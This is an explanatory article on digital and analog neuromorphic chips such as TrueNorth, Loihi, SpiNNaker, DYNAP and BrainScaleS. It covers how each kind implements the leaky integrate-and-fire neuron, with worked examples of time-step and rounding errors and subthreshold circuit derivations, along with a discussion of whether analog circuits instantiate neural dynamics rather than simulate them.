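# Digital and Analog Neuromorphic Chips: Simulating or Instantiating Neural Dynamics

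## Spiking neurons, two kinds of chip and the question they raise

Neuromorphic chips are integrated circuits that run networks of artificial neurons. Like neurons in a brain, these communicate through brief pulses and do little between them. In a digital chip, such as Intel's Loihi, a neuron is a set of numbers in memory that logic circuits recalculate at regular intervals. In an analog chip, such as DYNAP-SE2 from Zurich, each neuron is a small circuit whose voltage or current rises and falls continuously, roughly as the voltage of a living cell does. The two kinds often implement the same textbook equation. Engineers care about the difference because it affects size, power and reliability. Some philosophers care because certain theories of consciousness distinguish between calculating what a brain does and actually doing it.

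### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A living neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is around 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside, and signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, often about 15 mV above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where an arriving spike drives a small current into the next neuron. Each synapse has its own strength, or weight. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely to fire.

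A spiking neuron model turns this into equations. The workhorse of the field is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dv/dt = −v + input

Here v is the membrane voltage measured from its resting level. The input is the combined effect of the synapses, expressed in millivolts as the level at which v would eventually settle. The −v term represents charge leaking through the membrane, which happens faster at higher voltages. The time constant τ determines how quickly v responds. When v reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike and v resets to zero.

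Take τ = 20 ms, a steady input of 20 mV and a threshold of 15 mV. At first v rises by 1 mV per millisecond. By the time it reaches 10 mV the leak cancels half the input, and the climb has slowed to half that rate. The exact solution, in millivolts and milliseconds, is

v(t) = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

which gives 7.9 mV after 10 ms and 12.6 mV after 20 ms. The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) has shrunk to one quarter, so the first spike comes at t = 20 ln 4 = 27.7 ms. If the input stays on, the neuron fires every 27.7 ms, about 36 times a second. With an input of 14 mV it would never fire, because v would level off below the threshold.

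*Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023), a proposal for a common format for describing such networks, treats neuron models as hybrid systems that combine continuous-time dynamics with discrete events. The example fits this description, with a smooth climb followed by a jump. Its equation contains no time step, and one is added only to solve it on a digital machine.

An analog designer can build the equation instead. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes the basic circuit in a line: a capacitor stores the neuron's potential, and a comparator fires when that potential exceeds a threshold voltage. Practical chips often go further. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg, has circuits for a richer model with two extra terms, one for a sharp upswing near threshold and one for a slow current that adapts the neuron to its own firing. Users can switch both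 terms off, according to *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), and the leaky integrate-and-fire model is what remains. In the notation of *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), slightly simplified, the remainder reads

C dV/dt = g (V_rest − V) + I

where C is a capacitance, g a leak conductance and I the input current. Divide through by g, measure the voltage from rest, and this is the earlier equation with τ = C/g. The experiments in that paper ran 1,000 times faster than biology. At such a speed the first spike of the worked example would come after 27.7 microseconds.

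### Mead's idea and what became of the word

Carver Mead coined the term "neuromorphic" at Caltech in the late 1980s. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead argued for the approach on the grounds of energy efficiency. Mead estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient than the digital technology of the day, but did not attribute the gap to the transistors themselves. One digital operation used about a million times the energy of switching a single transistor. By Mead's account, a factor of 100 came from charging wires and a factor of 10,000 from the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Digital design takes the physics of a transistor, "mashing it down into a 1 or a 0", and then laboriously rebuilds multiplication out of logic gates.

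Mead proposed to let the physics supply the basic operations. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, and a capacitance integrates current over time. The current through a transistor can also grow exponentially with its control voltage, as the current through a nerve membrane does. A designer who works this way needs almost no extra circuitry to compute the sum and the integral in the neuron equation. Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, an early example, used a mesh of resistive elements to average the light falling on neighbouring points. Its output was the difference between the light at each point and that average.

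Mead saw nothing magical in the nervous system and expected electronics to emulate anything it does once engineers understood the principles. This work did not rest on a theory of mind.

*Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"* (Indiveri, 2021), an editorial that launched a journal for the field, describes the original aim as emulating the physics of neural computation directly, using transistors in the subthreshold regime, where currents are very small. Researchers later applied the term "neuromorphic" to purely digital chips, conventional processors running spiking networks, new kinds of memory device and even algorithms. According to Indiveri, only a small number of academic groups still follow the original approach.

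That history is open to some dispute. A lecture slide titled *Neuromorphic engineering* gives the field's "original definition" as the development of artificial systems that use the physical properties of nervous systems or the information representations found in them, and it lists analog circuitry among the things the field should not be confused with. Because the definition requires only one of the two, a digital chip that passes spikes around qualifies as neuromorphic.

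IBM's TrueNorth, introduced in 2014, did the most to make digital chips respectable. Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, call it a milestone because it reached an energy efficiency that many had assumed would require analog circuits. They work at Intel and built a digital chip themselves, so they are not neutral, but IBM's announcement, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), gives striking figures of a million neurons on a chip that drew 70 milliwatts.

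### Five families of chip

TrueNorth and Loihi have purpose-built digital circuits for updating neurons. SpiNNaker, from Manchester, is also digital, but it runs the neurons as software on many small general-purpose processors. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019) describes how each processor simulates its neurons for a time step, typically 1 ms, and the processors then exchange spikes.

DYNAP and BrainScaleS are mixed-signal chips, with analog neurons and digital circuitry that carries their spikes. *A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures* (Moradi, Qiao and colleagues, 2017) presented DYNAP-SE, the first of the two DYNAP chips discussed here. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes the current Heidelberg hardware. The SpiNNaker figure in the table comes from a comparison in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological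 Intelligence* (2025). The years mark when the makers unveiled or published each chip.

| Chip | Maker | Year | Neurons | Number of neurons | Source for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | University of Manchester | 2012 | Digital, in software | About 1,000 per core, 18 cores per chip | *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* |
| TrueNorth | IBM | 2014 | Digital | 1 million | *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* |
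| DYNAP-SE | University of Zurich and ETH Zurich | 2017 | Analog | 1,024 | Moradi and colleagues |
| Loihi | Intel | 2018 | Digital | 131,072 | Davies and colleagues |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | 2022 | Analog | 512 | Ilmberger and Schemmel |

The gap in size has widened since. Loihi 2 holds up to a million neurons, and *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) mentions systems of 1,152 chips with 1.15 billion neurons. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that SpiNNaker2 runs more than 150,000 neurons per chip at a 1 ms time step. The review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 as the most advanced neuromorphic processors and notes that TrueNorth has reached the end of its life. On the analog side, the Heidelberg system will have about 12,000 neurons when fully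 equipped with 24 chips.

Part of the reason is that digital neurons can share hardware. A digital chip mostly has virtual neurons, which are stored as numbers in memory and take turns using a common circuit, an arrangement called time-multiplexing. An analog neuron's voltage changes continuously, so the neuron needs its own circuit for as long as the network runs. Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DYNAP-SE2*, emphasize that every neuron and every synapse on the second DYNAP chip has its own physical circuit.

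IBM advertised in its announcement that TrueNorth "has no clock", and Loihi also uses asynchronous circuits, which pass signals along as they become ready, without waiting for a global tick. This language causes confusion because the neurons on both chips are still not continuous. Loihi's cores exchange messages that keep them all on the same time step, and Davies and colleagues describe its neurons as a "digital, discrete-time computational model".

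### Calculating the equation and obeying it

The worked example can run on either kind of chip. A digital chip with a 1 ms step stores a number for v, replaces it with a larger one at each step, and registers the first spike at step 28. In the analog circuit, charge builds up on a capacitor, the voltage rises through every intermediate value, and the comparator fires when the voltage reaches the threshold. It is natural to say that the first chip calculates the equation's solution while the second obeys the equation. The question is whether this difference is one between simulating a neuron's dynamics and instantiating them.

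A system simulates something, in the sense used here, if its states map onto the states of a model of that thing, whatever the physical process. It instantiates a property if it has the property itself. A program that simulates a forest fire doesn't burn anything, but a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. Much of the argument about conscious machines is about whether simulating consciousness would also produce it, as with addition, or would not, as with fire.

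Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. If it is true, a digital chip and an analog chip that perform the same computation are either both conscious or both not conscious, however their transistors work.

Biological naturalism is a family of views on which consciousness depends on properties of living systems or brains that ordinary computers lack. Proponents disagree about which properties these are. Candidates range from metabolism to the particular causal powers of nerve tissue.

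*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper about neuromorphic computers, describes David Chalmers's claim that someone whose neurons were replaced one by one with digital chips would notice no change in experience. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a perfect replacement for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it. An analog neuron falls between Chalmers's chips and a duplicate. It has a continuously changing voltage, which the digital chips need not have, but it has no metabolism or ion channels and little or no chemistry. A biological naturalist therefore has to say which property matters for experience before the analog chip can count as evidence for or against any view.

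The phrase "obeys the equation" can also mislead, because the transistors in Loihi follow continuous physical laws just as those in DYNAP do. But Loihi stores v as a pattern of bits, so no single physical quantity in it follows the curve of v. The analog chip has such a quantity, though it matches the equation only approximately, and only after rescaling. BrainScaleS-2 runs a thousand times faster than biological neurons, and an early silicon neuron by Mahowald and Rodney Douglas used voltages about ten times those of the cortical cell they plotted beside it. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation is itself a drastic simplification of a neuron, so a circuit could instantiate its dynamics perfectly and still share rather little with a living cell.

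Engineers tend to say that analog circuits "emulate" neurons and digital ones "simulate" them, which seems to answer the question. Mead's group was already using both verbs in 1989, when Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues wrote in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* that analog technology allows researchers to both simulate and emulate biological systems. Richter and colleagues say that DYNAP-SE2 "directly emulates" the dynamics of neurons and synapses, and Indiveri makes much the same distinction.

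But writers don't always reserve "emulate" for analog chips. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) says the large SpiNNaker machine, which is entirely digital, could "emulate" roughly a billion neurons. Even Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, describes the floating-point arithmetic of digital training as an attempt to emulate a system with smooth derivatives, when asking why anyone would fake continuous variables with binary ones. Programmers also call software that imitates a chip an emulator. The choice of verb usually shows which kind of circuit the writer has in mind, but it is not evidence that the circuit has anything a simulation lacks.

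## How a digital spiking chip updates its neurons

TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker all update their virtual neurons in turn, once per time step, but they differ in how much of the procedure is fixed in hardware. TrueNorth's procedure is the simplest of the three.

### One time step in a TrueNorth core

A TrueNorth chip has 4,096 cores. Each core has 256 neurons and 256 input lines, which IBM calls axons after the output fibres of living neurons. Any axon can connect to any neuron in its core, so there is room for 65,536 synapses. Alcarez-Icaza Rivera, Arthur and colleagues (2015), in *Multiplexing physical neurons to optimize power and area*, a patent by TrueNorth's designers, set out the procedure for one step:

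1. Spikes reach the core as small packets, each carrying the address of an axon. The core stores them in a scheduler, a small memory with a row for each coming time step and a column for each axon.
2. When a step begins, a controller reads the scheduler's row for that step. The row is a string of ones and zeros that marks the axons with a spike due.
3. The controller fetches the first neuron's record, which contains its connections, weights, leak, threshold and stored voltage.
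4. Wherever an active axon connects to the neuron, an adder adds the matching weight to the voltage. It then applies the leak.
5. A comparator checks the result against the threshold. If the voltage is higher, the core sends out a spike packet and resets the voltage to zero.
6. The controller writes the voltage back to memory and fetches the next neuron.

The patent gives the example of a small core with nine axons and nine neurons. Spikes are due on four of the axons, and the neurons receive, in order, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 2, 4 and 2 spikes. A neuron needs more than two spikes to fire, so only the fifth and eighth do.

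The controller updates the last neuron well after the first, but in the model all the neurons update at the same moment. The order in which the circuit goes through them doesn't affect the result, because a new spike never takes effect in the step that produced it. A scheduler holds the spike until a later step, even if the sending and receiving neurons are in the same core.

The scheduler also evens out differences in how long spikes take to travel. In one of the patent's examples, a spike takes 3 to 9 time steps to cross the network, and the scheduler makes every spike take 9. A spike that arrives after 3 steps waits another 6.

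TrueNorth's time step, or tick, is normally 1 ms. Because 256 neurons share one circuit, each gets at most 3.9 microseconds of the circuit's time per tick. For the other 996 microseconds, the neuron's voltage is stored unchanged. The circuit often takes much less time to update each neuron. University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture*, a lecture based on IBM's papers, gives a top speed of 21,000 ticks per second when network activity is fairly low. At that speed, a tick lasts 48 microseconds, which leaves under 0.2 microseconds per neuron.

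Time-multiplexing saves a lot of circuitry. The neuron circuit that Cassidy, Merolla and colleagues (2013) designed for TrueNorth, described in *Cognitive computing building block*, needs only 1,272 logic gates. According to the Utah lecture's breakdown, 348 of these generate random numbers. Because 256 neurons share the circuit, it works out to about five gates per neuron. Each neuron's record takes up 410 bits of memory, of which 256 hold the connections and the rest hold the voltage, weights, threshold and other settings. A bit of on-chip memory normally takes six transistors, so each neuron needs about 2,500 transistors for storage, far more than its share of the logic.

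Dharmendra Modha, who led the project at IBM, wrote that the team had cut the area of its 2011 prototype core 15-fold and its power 100-fold before putting 4,096 cores on a chip. The move from a 45-nanometre to a 28-nanometre manufacturing process would account for a factor of about 2.6 in area. Sharing the neuron circuit probably explains much of the rest.

Designers can choose how many neurons share a circuit according to engineering convenience. The patent also covers cores with several circuits, each serving some of the neurons, and larger arrangements in which neurons from different cores share one circuit. Switching between these arrangements would leave the model's spikes unchanged, though it would change the chip's size, speed and power use.

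TrueNorth's neuron differs from the textbook one in its leak. In the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, the leak grows with the voltage, but the update rule in Ottati's guide to the chip's design, *TrueNorth*, subtracts a fixed amount at every step. The voltage therefore climbs in a straight line under a steady input. A programmer could tune the leak so that the neuron from the worked example fires at step 28, but after ten steps its voltage would be only 5.4 mV, while the textbook neuron's would be near 8 mV.

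The fixed leak avoids a multiplication, and users can recover some of the lost variety by combining neurons. The Utah lecture mentions a library of more than 50 behaviours, including 20 standard firing patterns that each take one to three TrueNorth neurons.

### Loihi's update rule

Loihi keeps the proportional leak. Its designers describe the chip as approximating continuous dynamics with time steps of a fixed size. Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021), in *Brian2Loihi*, show what the approximation consists of. They start from a continuous equation for the voltage below threshold:

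dv/dt = −v/τ + I

This is the equation from the worked example with the input written differently. I is now the rate at which the input raises the voltage, so a neuron that would settle at 20 mV with τ = 20 ms has an I of 1 mV per millisecond.

The simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer is the forward Euler method. It takes the rate of change at the start of a time step and assumes that the rate holds until the end:

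v[t] = v[t−1] − v[t−1]/τ + I[t]

Division is awkward in hardware. Loihi replaces τ with a whole number δ between 0 and 4,096, where τ = 4096/δ, and the update becomes

v[t] = v[t−1] × (4096 − δ)/4096 + I[t]

Because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, the circuit can divide by it just by shifting the binary digits twelve places. Michaelis and colleagues found that this rule matches the one in Intel's documentation.

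The input current has a similar rule with its own decay. When a spike arrives through a synapse, the current jumps by the synapse's weight and then fades over the following steps:

I[t] = I[t−1] × (4096 − δ_I)/4096 + the weights of the synapses that received a spike

A constant bias can be added to it, and that is the simplest way to supply the worked example's steady input.

Loihi and TrueNorth also handle weights differently. A TrueNorth core goes through its neurons and checks each one's connections against the list of active axons. In Loihi, according to Davies and colleagues, the receiving core copies each incoming spike to all its target neurons, with each connection's weight and a delay of up to 63 time steps. TrueNorth's method makes the time per step more predictable, whereas the amount of work in Loihi depends on the number of spikes.

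### Errors from time steps and whole numbers

With a 1 ms step, Euler's method turns the worked example into a short calculation. Each step keeps 95% of the old voltage and adds 1 mV, which gives 1, 1.95, 2.85 and so on. After n steps the voltage in millivolts is

v = 20 (1 − 0.95^n)

It first exceeds 15 mV at n = 28, when the exact solution has the spike at 27.7 ms.

That result is partly luck, though it looks like the best a 1 ms step could do. The rate of change falls throughout each step, but Euler's method treats it as constant, so the calculated voltage is higher than the true one. After ten steps it is 8.03 mV instead of 7.87, and after twenty it is 12.83 instead of 12.64. The calculated curve would cross the threshold at about 27.03 ms, which is too early. But the chip tests the threshold only once per step. At step 27 the voltage is 14.993 mV, just below the threshold, so the neuron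 doesn't fire until step 28. This delay happens to cancel much of the error from Euler's method.

With a coarser step of 5 ms, the same neuron fires after 25 ms instead of the correct 27.7 ms. A step of 0.1 ms gives the correct time, but the chip has to do ten times as many updates as with a 1 ms step. Even errors of a fraction of a millisecond build up when a neuron fires repeatedly. With the 1 ms step, the neuron's 36th spike comes at 1,008 ms, about 10 ms late.

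Using whole numbers also introduces errors. For τ to be exactly 20 steps, δ would have to be 204.8. The nearest available value is 205, which makes τ 19.98 steps, a negligible difference.

The scale of the voltage can matter more. Loihi stores the voltage as an integer, so a programmer has to decide how many units make a millivolt, and thresholds come in multiples of 64. At 64 units to the millivolt, the threshold is 960 and the input adds 64 at each step. Loihi rounds the leak up to the next whole unit, so the voltage loses slightly more than it should. Calculated by hand, the voltage is 953 at step 27 and 969 at step 28, so the neuron fires on time.

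Suppose the threshold is 64 units and the input is 4 units per step. In exact arithmetic, the voltage would rise past the threshold towards about 80. In Loihi's arithmetic, it stops at 60 because the leak at that point, 3.003 units, rounds up to 4 and cancels the input, so the neuron never fires. Thresholds can go up to about 8.4 million units, so nobody needs to work this coarsely, but the example shows that rounding can prevent firing altogether as well as make a neuron's behaviour less precise.

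Loihi uses fewer bits for weights, normally 8 for the main part of each weight, with a separate exponent to scale it. If a group of synapses includes both positive and negative weights, one of those bits stores the sign and the main part can take only even values, so a weight of 101 becomes 100.

One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. A leak of 3.003 units would then become 3 about 997 times in 1,000, and the stalled neuron would keep climbing. Loihi uses stochastic rounding for weights that change through learning, but not for voltages. Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues in the Manchester group behind SpiNNaker apply it to the neuron equations in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*. They use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with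 an agreed position for the binary point, so that a processor can handle fractions with integer arithmetic.

A programmer can remove nearly all of Euler's error in the worked example by setting δ to 200 instead of 205 and reducing the input by about 2%. The multiplier is then very close to e^(−1/20), the factor by which the exact solution decays in a millisecond. The chip still tests the threshold only at whole steps.

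The choice of numerical method becomes part of what the chip runs. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* notes that digital instructions in general intertwine the desired dynamics with a technique for numerical integration. The continuous equation specifies neither a time step δ nor a rounding rule, so two digital chips can implement the same equation and still produce spikes at different times.

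### Neurons as programs

On the first Loihi, users could change a neuron's parameters but not its basic equation. In *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies* (Cutress, 2021), Davies, who heads Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, said this had proved a limitation because more complex neuron models turned out to be more useful than the team had expected. For example, the team wanted a neuron that oscillates like a pendulum when a spike arrives, instead of just decaying, but Loihi couldn't support it.

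Loihi 2 runs a short user-written program for each neuron. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* (2021) lists the available instructions, which include reading and writing the neuron's variables, adding, multiplying, shifting, comparing two values, skipping ahead depending on the result, and sending a spike. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only a few of them. Its program reads the voltage, multiplies it by the decay factor, shifts the result right, and adds the input. It then sends a spike if the sum exceeds the threshold, and stores the new voltage.

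The pendulum-like neuron needs two numbers in place of one. Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Video and Audio Processing with Loihi 2*, write its state as a complex number z, with the update

z[t] = λ e^(iω) z[t−1] + a

where a is the input. At each step the program rotates z by an angle ω and shrinks it by a factor λ, so that its real part swings back and forth as it dies away. Shrestha and colleagues used 200 such neurons to pick out the frequencies in a sound.

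In the first Loihi, a spike is either present or absent, as in the textbook model, but in Loihi 2 it can also carry an integer, which the receiving synapse multiplies by its weight. Intel calls these graded spikes and says they can carry up to 32 bits, though Shrestha and colleagues give the limit as 24. According to Intel, 8 bits are usually enough and add very little to energy use.

A Loihi 2 core can hold up to 8,192 neurons, compared with 1,024 on the original Loihi. The actual number depends on how much memory each neuron uses. Loihi allocated 24 bytes of state to every neuron, while Loihi 2 allows from 0 to 4,096 bytes. A core has 192 kilobytes of memory, so it could hold at most 48 neurons of the largest size, even with no room left for synapses.

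Davies acknowledged that none of this copies biology, which "doesn't have programmable neurons". Living brains contain thousands of types of neuron, so Intel had to choose between building a thousand different fixed circuits and building one kind that can run different programs.

SpiNNaker had taken that approach much further from the start by running its neurons in software. Programmers can write any neuron model that fits in memory and finishes in time on its ARM processors, the family found in most phones. The original SpiNNaker's processors run at about 200 MHz, which is 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond. With 1,000 neurons on a processor, each neuron gets about 200 cycles per 1 ms step, including its share of the work of handling incoming spikes, so the model has to be simple.

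Those processors also lack hardware for floating-point numbers, the format most scientific software uses for arithmetic. This is why fixed-point rounding matters so much to the Manchester group. SpiNNaker2's newer ARM processors have floating-point hardware, along with special circuits for functions such as the exponential. With 152 processors and 150,000 neurons per chip, each processor again handles roughly 1,000 neurons.

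The table compares the time available to each neuron, assuming a full core and a 1 ms step.

| Chip | What updates the neurons | Neurons that share it | Time per neuron per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Fixed circuit with a constant leak | 256 | 3.9 microseconds |
| Loihi | Fixed circuit with a proportional leak | Up to 1,024 | 0.98 microseconds |
| Loihi 2 | Circuit that runs short neuron programs | Up to 8,192 | 0.12 microseconds |
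| SpiNNaker | ARM processor running software | About 1,000 | About 1 microsecond |
| SpiNNaker2 | ARM processor with helper circuits | About 1,000 | About 1 microsecond |

### Chips without a global clock

The word "clocked", often used to contrast digital chips with analog ones, mostly doesn't fit Loihi and TrueNorth. In an ordinary processor, a clock signal reaches every part of the chip billions of times a second, and circuits pass on their results when it ticks. Loihi's neuron cores and the network between them have no such signal. Slides by Davies (2018) list only the small conventional processors at the edge of the chip as synchronous, or clocked.

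TrueNorth combines asynchronous and clocked circuits. According to the Utah lecture, the scheduler, controller and router are asynchronous, while the circuit that does the neuron arithmetic has a local clock and runs only when the controller sends it instructions. Every core also receives one slow signal, a tick every 1 ms that starts each time step. Ottati describes this signal as a clock tick, although IBM's slogan is that the chip has no clock. Both descriptions are defensible, because the signal coordinates the model but, unlike a processor's clock, lets the circuits run at their own pace between ticks.

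Before a Loihi core can begin step 101, it must confirm that it has received every spike from step 100. Davies, Lines and Tse (2018), in *Neuromorphic Core And Chip Traffic Control*, an Intel patent application, consider waiting for a fixed period. The wait would have to be long enough for the slowest spike on the busiest step, so the chip would sit idle for part of most steps. They use a procedure called barrier synchronisation instead.

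The cores sit in a rectangular grid. When the core in the southeast corner has finished sending its spikes, it sends messages called tokens to its neighbours to the north and west. Each neighbour waits for all the tokens it should receive, finishes sending its own spikes and then sends tokens onward. The tokens travel through the same channels as the spikes and push any remaining spikes ahead of them. Once this wave of tokens reaches the northwest corner, the chip exchanges tokens with any other chips in the system. A second wave then returns to the southeast. When it passes a core, that core has received all its spikes for the current step and can begin the next step.

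It begins immediately, without waiting for the wave to finish. For a short time, cores in the northwest are working on step 101 while cores in the southeast are still on step 100. A spike from an early core can overtake the tokens, so each spike message carries a bit or two to identify its time step, and a core that receives one too soon stores it for later. At a given instant, the model may therefore not be at a single time step, although every neuron still goes through the same steps in the same order.

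Davies and colleagues compare the procedure to the feedback that synchronises activity between brain regions, but call their own version "comparatively brute force". The comparison is loose, because brain rhythms make neurons more likely to fire together without making every neuron in the brain wait until the last spike has arrived.

Steps on Loihi can take different amounts of real time. Users can hold the chip to 1 ms per step, which is common when it has to respond to the outside world. Otherwise, each step takes as long as its calculations and messages require, so a step with many spikes lasts longer than one with few, though both count as one step in the model.

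Intel reports that Loihi 2 can complete a step in under 200 nanoseconds. At that rate, the neuron in the worked example would fire after less than 6 microseconds. But the figure can't apply to a full core of 8,192 neurons, because updating them in turn within 200 nanoseconds would leave about 24 picoseconds for each, far too little for even one instruction.

The update rule also does not fix how much model time a step represents. Michaelis and colleagues point out that t has no unit in Loihi's equations. A time constant of 20 steps means 20 ms only if the programmer decides that each step represents 1 ms. In the sound experiment, Shrestha and colleagues used 4,096 steps for each second of signal and let the chip run through them as fast as it could.

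Davies told Cutress that Loihi's neurons "operate as a dynamic system" that evolves over time and settles into a solution. This is accurate, because a rule that turns one state into the next defines a dynamical system. But Loihi's circuits calculate voltages only at discrete time steps.

Intel's design allows model time to stop. To inspect or change the network, a processor can mark its tokens with a request to pause. The cores then delay the next step while the processor reads and writes their memory, and resume when ordinary tokens return. A pause of any length leaves the stored voltages unchanged, whereas the charge on a capacitor would keep leaking.

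## How an analog circuit behaves like a neuron

The simplest analog neuron consists of a capacitor, a path through which charge leaks away, and a source of input current. The capacitor's voltage is proportional to the charge it stores. A cell membrane is also a capacitor, because it is a thin insulating film between two conducting solutions.

Charge doesn't disappear. Whatever flows in must either leak out or stay on the capacitor, so

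input current = leak current + C dV/dt

where C is the capacitance and C dV/dt is the rate at which charge builds up. If the leak current is proportional to the voltage above rest, with conductance g, this becomes

C dV/dt = g (V_rest − V) + I

This is the membrane equation, with τ = C/g. Loihi computes each new value of v by multiplying, shifting and adding. The capacitor's voltage follows the equation without these operations, because any charge that doesn't leak out through the conductance stays on the capacitor.

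The capacitor also stores the neuron's state. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (Indiveri and Sandamirskaya, 2019) contrasts this with time-multiplexed chips, which use energy to move each neuron's state to and from memory and need a timing signal to apply the leak.

The leak is the hard part to build. Capacitors take up a lot of space on a chip, so designers keep them to a few picofarads (pF). With 1 pF, a time constant of 20 ms requires a leak resistance of 20 billion ohms, and an ordinary resistor with that resistance would be far too big. According to *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (Chicca, Stefanini and colleagues, 2014), standard analog design leads either to bulky circuits or to neurons that run much faster than living ones. The designers of BrainScaleS accepted the faster speed, while the DYNAP designers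 avoided both outcomes by running transistors at extremely small currents.

### Transistors below threshold

A transistor has a source, a drain and a gate, and the voltage on the gate controls the current between the other two. Digital circuits use it as a switch that turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, in what engineers call the subthreshold or weak-inversion regime, a small current still flows:

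I = I_0 e^(κV/U_T)

Here V is the gate voltage relative to the source, and I_0 is the tiny current that flows when V is zero. The thermal voltage U_T is proportional to absolute temperature and is about 26 mV at room temperature. The factor κ, typically around 0.7, is the fraction of a change in gate voltage that reaches the silicon underneath. With these values, raising the gate voltage by 37 mV multiplies the current by e, or about 2.7, and raising it by 85 mV multiplies the current by ten.

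The current rises exponentially with the gate voltage because of heat, as Hynna and Boahen (2007) explain in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*. Electrons at the source face an energy barrier. Only the most energetic can cross it, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier by a proportional amount. Electrons that cross the barrier diffuse towards the drain, where the electron concentration is lower. Once the drain is about 100 mV above the source, raising the drain voltage further barely changes the current.

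### The integrator in DYNAP chips

The differential pair integrator, the basic circuit of the DYNAP chips, represents the membrane voltage as a current. This lets a device whose current depends exponentially on voltage produce a leak proportional to the membrane voltage. The capacitor's own voltage is then the logarithm of the current that represents the membrane voltage, so engineers call this a log-domain circuit.

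The capacitor sets the gate voltage of an output transistor, which produces the current I_out. A constant current I_τ drains the capacitor. A pair of transistors divides the input current I_in into a part I_2 that charges the capacitor and a part I_1 that bypasses it. A further current, I_th, sets how the division depends on the output. Chicca and colleagues derive the circuit's behaviour from these facts, assuming identical transistors in the subthreshold regime. In a slightly rearranged form, the derivation goes as follows:

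1. The output current is exponential in the capacitor voltage V, so it changes at the rate dI_out/dt = (κ/U_T) I_out dV/dt.
2. Charge conservation at the capacitor gives C dV/dt = I_2 − I_τ.
3. The voltages around a closed loop of transistors add up to zero. Because each current is exponential in a voltage, this sum of voltages becomes a relation between products of currents: I_th I_1 = I_out I_2. Since I_1 and I_2 add up to I_in, it follows that I_2 = I_in I_th/(I_th + I_out).

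Putting these together, with τ = C U_T/(κ I_τ), gives

τ dI_out/dt = −I_out + (I_in/I_τ) × I_th I_out/(I_th + I_out)

When I_out is much larger than I_th, the last fraction is almost equal to I_th, which leaves

τ dI_out/dt = −I_out + (I_th/I_τ) I_in

This is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation below threshold, with a current in place of the voltage.

In the integrator, a fixed drain on the capacitor produces exactly the textbook leak. With no input, the capacitor's voltage falls in a straight line, so a current that depends exponentially on that voltage decays exponentially. TrueNorth also removes a fixed amount at each step, but this makes its leak differ from the textbook one.

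For C = 1 pF, κ = 0.7 and a time constant of 20 ms, the drain current has to be

I_τ = C U_T/(κτ) ≈ 1.8 picoamperes (pA)

or about 11 million electrons per second. *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (2013) gives a similar example, in which 5 pA and about 1 pF produce a time constant of 10 ms. With κ = 0.7 the capacitance would be nearer 1.4 pF, so that figure is only approximate. The formula remains in use: *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) builds a new neuron from the same integrator.

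Richter and colleagues gave each DYNAP-SE2 neuron a larger capacitor of 7.72 pF, which needs a leak current of about 14 pA for a 20 ms time constant. With the leak at its minimum, they measured the voltage falling by 108 mV per second, which corresponds to a leak of about 0.8 pA. They conclude that a neuron can hold a memory for up to about five seconds. That is roughly how long the voltage would take to fall to zero from a firing threshold of 0.5 V. The time constant is only about a third of a second, because the output current shrinks by a factor of e for every 37 mV the voltage falls.

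The textbook equation holds only when I_out is well above I_th, but a DYNAP neuron's output starts near zero after each spike. The output grows exponentially at first, so its curve bends upwards where the textbook curve bends down. The effect on spike times depends on the settings. Suppose the output starts at a hundredth of I_th and would level off at 100 times I_th, and the neuron fires at three quarters of that level, as in the worked example. The full equation then gives a first spike at 29.8 ms, compared with 27.7 ms from the textbook equation. If the output would level off at only 10 times I_th, the spike comes at 43.7 ms. These differences arise because the leaky integrate-and-fire model only approximates the circuit's own equation, not because of a time step or rounding.

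### From integrator to neuron

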